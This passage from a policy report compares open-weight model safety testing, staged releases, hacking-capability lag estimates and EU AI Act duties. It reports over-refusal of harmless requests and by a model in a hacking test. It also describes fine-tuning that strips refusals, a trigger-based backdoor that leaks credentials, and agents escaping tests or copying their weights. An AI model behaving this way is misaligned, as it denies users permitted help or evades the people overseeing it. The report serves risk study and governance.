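|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
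| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

StrongREJECT scores no longer distinguish these models. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same score, but Inkling safely handled more than twice as many harmful requests on FORTRESS. Claude Fable 5 had the best result on harmful requests but evidently refused a great many harmless ones.

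These scores help a company that plans to run Inkling as published, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to publish it, because an attacker can train the refusals away. For that decision, Inkling's developer tested variants whose refusals it had suppressed. These tests probably capture much of what an ordinary attacker could get, since removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. But the model card gives no scores for the variants, only the conclusion that Inkling offers no material uplift beyond what open-weight models already provide. OpenAI published figures for its altered copies of gpt-oss, so outsiders could dispute them.

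### "In line with other open-weight models"

Thinking Machines Lab based its decision mainly on marginal risk. It acknowledged that Inkling could add risk even if it was not the most capable model, for example if it were easier to customise or run, or if its ability to handle images and sound made a harmful skill easier to use. It concluded that none of these factors was likely to add material risk.

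The hardware requirements support part of that conclusion. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs about 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, whereas the larger gpt-oss model needs 80 gigabytes. Few people could run Inkling at home, though other companies offer it over the internet. It was also not the strongest open model at release. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, it scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

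The company found Inkling "in line with other open-weight models" in all three parts of its own evaluations, but those models may be a low standard of comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

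No one would have expected this from GLM-5.2's score of 71.3% on FORTRESS. The tasks were different, and a model may refuse a request that sounds criminal but carry out one that looks like ordinary technical work.

Inkling has a similar weakness and sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. The model card describes this as consistent with any open-weight model and advises companies to add their own filters. Someone who wants the harmful output will not add them, even if honest companies do.

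### GLM-5.3 and staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, for instance first to selected researchers, then through a monitored online service, and finally by publishing the weights for download. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model.

Thinking Machines Lab also sees staged release as a way to give defenders a head start. Defenders learn to protect themselves by working with capable models, but each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages must be short enough that what defenders learn is still current at the end. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It adds that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve.

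The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its dual-use risks. Selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, describe this process but do not report what the partners found, how long each stage lasted or whether anything changed as a result.

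Later tests showed why caution was reasonable. A study dated 29 October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its research, examined how GLM-5.3 could exploit security fixes in Firefox. When an open-source project fixes a flaw, the fix can be visible in the public code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

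An outsider cannot tell whether Z.AI's partners had already noticed this ability and accepted it. Partners who noticed it would also have needed to warn the people who could act on it. Software makers can respond to this kind of attack by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but a staged release helps only if they hear about the problem before the weights are out.

A staged release also doesn't reveal every kind of misuse. People who use a monitored service know that the company can see what they do and ban them, so those with the worst intentions have reason to wait for the download. An ordinary API also doesn't let users retrain the model, and most of the harm from image generators came from retraining. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to about a thousand researchers before publishing it, but that did not prevent the retrained variants. Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines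 Lab lists among its possible stages, would show a developer more of what people want to change, though still only what they are willing to do under supervision.

### Testing a range of possible versions

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework that describes the GLM-5.3 release. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge the range of versions others might make from a model. People can fine-tune the model, merge it with another, remove parts of it, compress it, edit particular weights, hide a backdoor in it or train a different model on its answers. Testers need the weights because questioning the model through a chat window shows only part of what it could be made to do.

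The framework distinguishes four levels of attacker: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Ordinary users pose more risk than their skills suggest, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. Civitai's users shared model variants for generating faces in a similar way, and most people who downloaded a variant had not trained it. A developer that considers only whether a typical user could remove the safeguards will therefore underestimate the risk.

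Tse and colleagues combine four factors to decide whether a release is acceptable:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the rules and oversight there. With open weights, it could be a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised home computer.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This includes attackers, but also human error and faults in the model.
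- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible without additional safeguards. For an open model, it means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order.

A release becomes unacceptable when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next, after defences have improved. Open release can strengthen those defences by giving defenders the model, but only if they adapt faster than attackers.

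For any given harm, Tse and colleagues would set a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model becomes unacceptable when it scores 60 on a hacking test. The developer of an open model might allow only 50, because it can't monitor or ban users. If it expects fine-tuning to add 15 points, the unmodified model should score no more than 35. A developer that has tested a fine-tuned copy should apply the limit of 50 to that copy's score, which already includes the effect of fine-tuning.

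The framework itself contains no such numbers. It recommends a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, and nobody has a common unit for comparing a society's resilience with a model's danger. METR had run into the same difficulty with OpenAI's judgement of gpt-oss. The four factors are a useful list of what developers should consider, but two developers could apply them to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

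The assessment places a model in one of three zones. The developer can release a model in the green zone with ordinary precautions, provided that its likely modified versions are also acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

The framework is more specific about when to test again. It calls for new tests after a material change in the training data, the methods used after the main training, or the model's design, tools or form of release. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously only available online changes its form of release, so the developer should test it again first, even if the weights have not changed. This is sensible because the earlier tests relied on safeguards that people who have the weights can switch off.

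These triggers apply to changes the developer makes. When someone else retrains a downloaded copy, nothing prompts a new test, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. Tse and colleagues suggest searching public hosting sites for modified versions and sharing warnings between companies, but admit that these methods do not solve the problem.

### How far open models trail

Developers of open models have an advantage in judging risk because closed models usually reach a given level of skill first. By the time an open model catches up, companies hosting similar closed models have seen months of real use. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework suggests treating misuse of those services as a guide to how people may misuse the open model.

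In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. AISI matched open models with closed ones that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones for experts with ten years of it, and each model had five attempts per task. AISI also ran the models in simulated computer networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

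GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking when it was released. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

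AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' ability because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

Open models can fall further behind closed models in ability even as the delay between them shrinks. If the best closed models gain two points a month on a test and open models trail by five months, the gap is ten points. If closed models speed up to four points a month and the delay shrinks to four months, the gap grows to 16 points. Something similar may have happened in hacking. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded, and AISI said its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match them.

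The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open model on its hacking scale, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, but AISI used different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the lag had grown. For general abilities, Epoch AI had found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January.

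Price also affects what an attacker can do with a model. AISI estimates that one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one Claude run. The extra attempts would help little if the model kept getting stuck at the same step, but a test that gives every model the same number of tries will understate what the cheaper model can do on a fixed budget.

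### What open weights make possible

Publishing a model's weights has benefits that a more restricted release would lose, including better testing. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts researchers' uses of AI models into eight kinds. Five, including combining and compressing models, are possible only with the weights, and two more mostly require them. One of those two is examining a model's internal workings, which may reveal problems that its answers do not. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that after DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

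Outsiders can also check a developer's claims when the weights are public. Anyone with suitable computers could suppress Inkling's refusals and test whether it is as harmless as Thinking Machines Lab concluded. With a closed model, they would need the company's permission and could examine only what the company allowed.

An open model also stays the same until its user changes it. AISI points out that a provider cannot alter or withdraw a model that an organisation runs on its own computers. A hospital that has spent six months testing such a model can keep using the version it tested, whereas the provider of an online service may replace its model, as OpenAI did for everyone using ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o. Running the model itself also lets an organisation keep sensitive records in-house.

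Defenders value that kind of control during an attack. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, investigators may have to search logs that contain passwords and customers' data, which they may not want to send to another company. Closed models may also refuse to help, because examining an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. Refusals stopped SaferAI from finishing its test of Claude Opus 4.7, and they could stop a defender too. Tse and colleagues say defenders can adapt an open model and run it themselves for uses that include vulnerability research and incident response.

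Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising open systems would leave leadership in open models to other countries. The security claim is right in that openness alone does not determine how risky a product is. A bank running an open model behind good filters may be safer than a careless online service. But the bank's filters protect only its own customers, and the same weights are available to people who take no precautions. The benefits of openness are a strong reason to publish most models, but they have to be weighed against the harm a particular model could do if misused.

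### What adopters have to test

An organisation that downloads a model takes over much of the testing that a provider would otherwise do, often with little information to guide it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75.2% of the 500 had sections on safety. But many of the warnings were general, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and did not describe how anyone had tested the model or when it had failed. The cards also rarely identified which other models had supplied training data or shaped the model's behaviour.

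A model's popularity did not predict the quality of its documentation. Chae and colleagues measured quality partly by counting safety-related words, which shows whether a model card mentions a subject but not whether the information is useful. The documentation could therefore be worse than the counts suggest.

In joint guidance from October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA advise adopters to check that they have the right model before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Somebody may have altered the file before it reached the adopter. A cryptographic signature lets the adopter confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. If there is no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

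This order matters because tests of behaviour can miss deliberate tampering. As the guidance puts it, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to train a small open model from Alibaba to hand over a project's credentials whenever it encountered a particular trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger could run 100,000 ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below about three in 100,000, but only for prompts like those in the test, and an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

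A valid signature shows who published a model file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect against a fault or backdoor that was there from the start. Some model files can also run hidden programs as soon as someone opens them. Researchers at the security company F5 warn that scans by hosting sites do not guarantee safety, so an adopter needs to check the file before loading it.

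The adopter can then test behaviour, and should use the exact version it will deploy. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. Many adopters will prefer Inkling's compressed format because it needs less than a third of the memory of the full format, but they should not assume that safety scores for one format hold for the other. The same applies to a version the adopter has fine-tuned itself, as the experiment with warmer chatbots showed.

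Thinking Machines Lab tells adopters to evaluate Inkling for their own purpose, language and users, particularly if some of those users are vulnerable. It also advises against using the model for medical or legal decisions without further fine-tuning, field-specific tests and human oversight. Adopters who follow this advice have to test the model after fine-tuning it, because the extra training may invalidate some earlier results. The trial with 1,298 people suggests that tests of a medical chatbot should include members of the public using the finished product.

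Adopters do not have to do any of this to use Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and Chae and colleagues argue that this licence does not allow restrictions on use. Only 21.2% of the 500 models they studied came with an acceptable-use policy, and developers have few means of enforcing one.

Testing also has to continue after the product is in use. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for newly reported weaknesses, new methods of misuse and changes to the sites that distribute the model. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, which each adopter has to notice, test and install, whereas the provider of an online service can repair a fault for every user at once. Retraining may take a while, so the companies advise adopters to keep their own filters and access limits that they can change quickly.

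## European Union rules on testing models and their modifications

Developers of open-weight models have mostly decided for themselves what to test before release, but the European Union's AI Act now legally requires some of that testing. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them with fines.

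The Act leaves several questions open, such as who is responsible for a model that someone else has changed. The European Commission gives its answers in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Who has which duties

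The provider of a model is whoever develops or commissions it and offers it in the EU under their own name, even free of charge. A developer that uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face is still its provider. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that compute threshold, according to the technology news site The Stack.

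Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose a "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. A provider can contest the classification, but the Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

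A company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually the provider of a system, and its duties depend on what the product is for. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 to products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

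| Role | Main duties related to testing | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the testing and its results; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Modifier who uses more than a third of the original training compute | Document the change; also take on the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them | August 2025 |
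| Modifier who uses less | Usually none as a model provider | Not applicable |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the requirements for that use | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For now, the Act makes model developers responsible for most of the testing, although a company that builds a recruitment tool on a model knows far more than the model's developer about who will use the tool and how.

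### Evaluation before and after release

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release and use. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

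The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so a provider can't test only the uses it intends. Foreseeable modifications seem to count too, though the Commission does not say so outright. The Commission makes whoever modifies a model responsible for very large changes, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how these will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes, such as fine-tuning that removes refusals. If so, a developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would have good reason to run a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

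The duty to assess risk starts with the main training run and lasts as long as the model is in use. The European Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model. It suggests more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The Act does not settle how much testing is enough, but EU law requires any demand from a regulator to be proportionate. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that a demand must serve its purpose, be no more restrictive than an equally effective alternative, and not impose burdens that clearly outweigh its benefits. A laboratory trial with 153 novices gives information that no benchmark can, but takes months. Mougán and colleagues warn that regulators have little guidance on when they can justify demanding such a trial.

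The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains more specific measures. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

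ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them and to monitor them after release. The Commission's FAQ requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators might use inconsistent methods at first, and said it might develop a common approach. That approach would also need to cover the evaluators' independence, since OpenAI had to approve what METR published about the gpt-oss tests.

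After release, providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission says these include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its weights or a model copying its own weights out. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, as had happened at Anthropic.

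### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their special duties.

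In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests, where these incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act may not cover them because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a company may be testing such a model when an agent escapes.

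The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model providers yet, and says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

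### Open-weight models

Unless a model has systemic risk, a provider that publishes it under a free and open-source licence does not have to document its testing for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. To qualify for this exemption, the provider cannot charge for access or use, and it must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence may include reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses.

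The reasoning is that open models support research and are already transparent. But published weights do not show how the developer tested the model, and many model cards are vague about it.

The exemption may cover some capable models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. If the chips averaged 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the 10^25 that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The total may be higher, since computing used to generate private training data also counts. Still, OpenAI may have tested the worst case more thoroughly than the Act required.

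### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

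The limit depends on the size of the original training run because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more computing. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones.

For gpt-oss, a third of the original training compute is 700,000 chip-hours, assuming that the modifier uses the same chips equally well. A company that spent 800,000 chip-hours retraining it on harmless text to improve its grammar in the EU's 24 official languages would use 38% of the original compute and become a provider. Someone who removed the model's refusals in 100 chip-hours would use about 0.005% and would not become a provider. Nor would an attacker who spent $1 million on malicious fine-tuning, which at $2 per chip-hour buys 500,000 chip-hours, or 24%.

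The company would normally have duties only for what it changed, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the retrained one would be presumed under the Act to have it too. The company would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, and reduce its risks, even if it had only improved the model's Finnish and Greek.

### Whether computing power is the right measure

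The Commission defends the rule by arguing that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). If every small change made someone a provider, students and small companies would face duties designed for large developers, and the AI Office could not supervise them all. The rule also leaves the main duty with the original developer, which knows how it trained the model and is better able to test it. The Commission expects few modifications to make someone a provider at present, but more to do so in future.

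Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power and so fall below any such threshold. The problem also affects models without open weights. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers used the developer's own fine-tuning service to compromise a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

The criticism is correct about computing power, but the law may be more flexible than the figure of one third suggests, because that figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a very capable model had become a provider, even if they used little computing power. However, its FAQ presents one third as the dividing line. Classifying an anonymous uploader as a provider would also achieve little, because such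 a person is unlikely to evaluate anything. Requiring the original developer to test what happens when others remove the safeguards is more useful.

The rules leave a more serious gap for models below the systemic-risk line. The original developer has no special duty to evaluate how dangerous an altered version might be, and a person who makes a small alteration usually has none either. Gomes notes that other laws may still apply, including product liability for companies that deploy modified models.

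The EU uses a different test for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without significant technical modification". A developer could hardly rely on a removable filter like Stable Diffusion's. It is less clear whether adding a LoRA file for someone's face would count as a significant modification.

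### American guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on running tests, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments until the end of March and does not appear to have published a final version.

The draft covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. It is meant for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. The AI Act and its guidelines deal mainly with who must test a model and for which risks, and contain much less on how to make a test valid. A European provider could therefore use the American advice to meet part of its legal duty. But the draft deals only with automated benchmarks. NIST acknowledges that these cannot meet every aim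 of an evaluation, and plans further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test.
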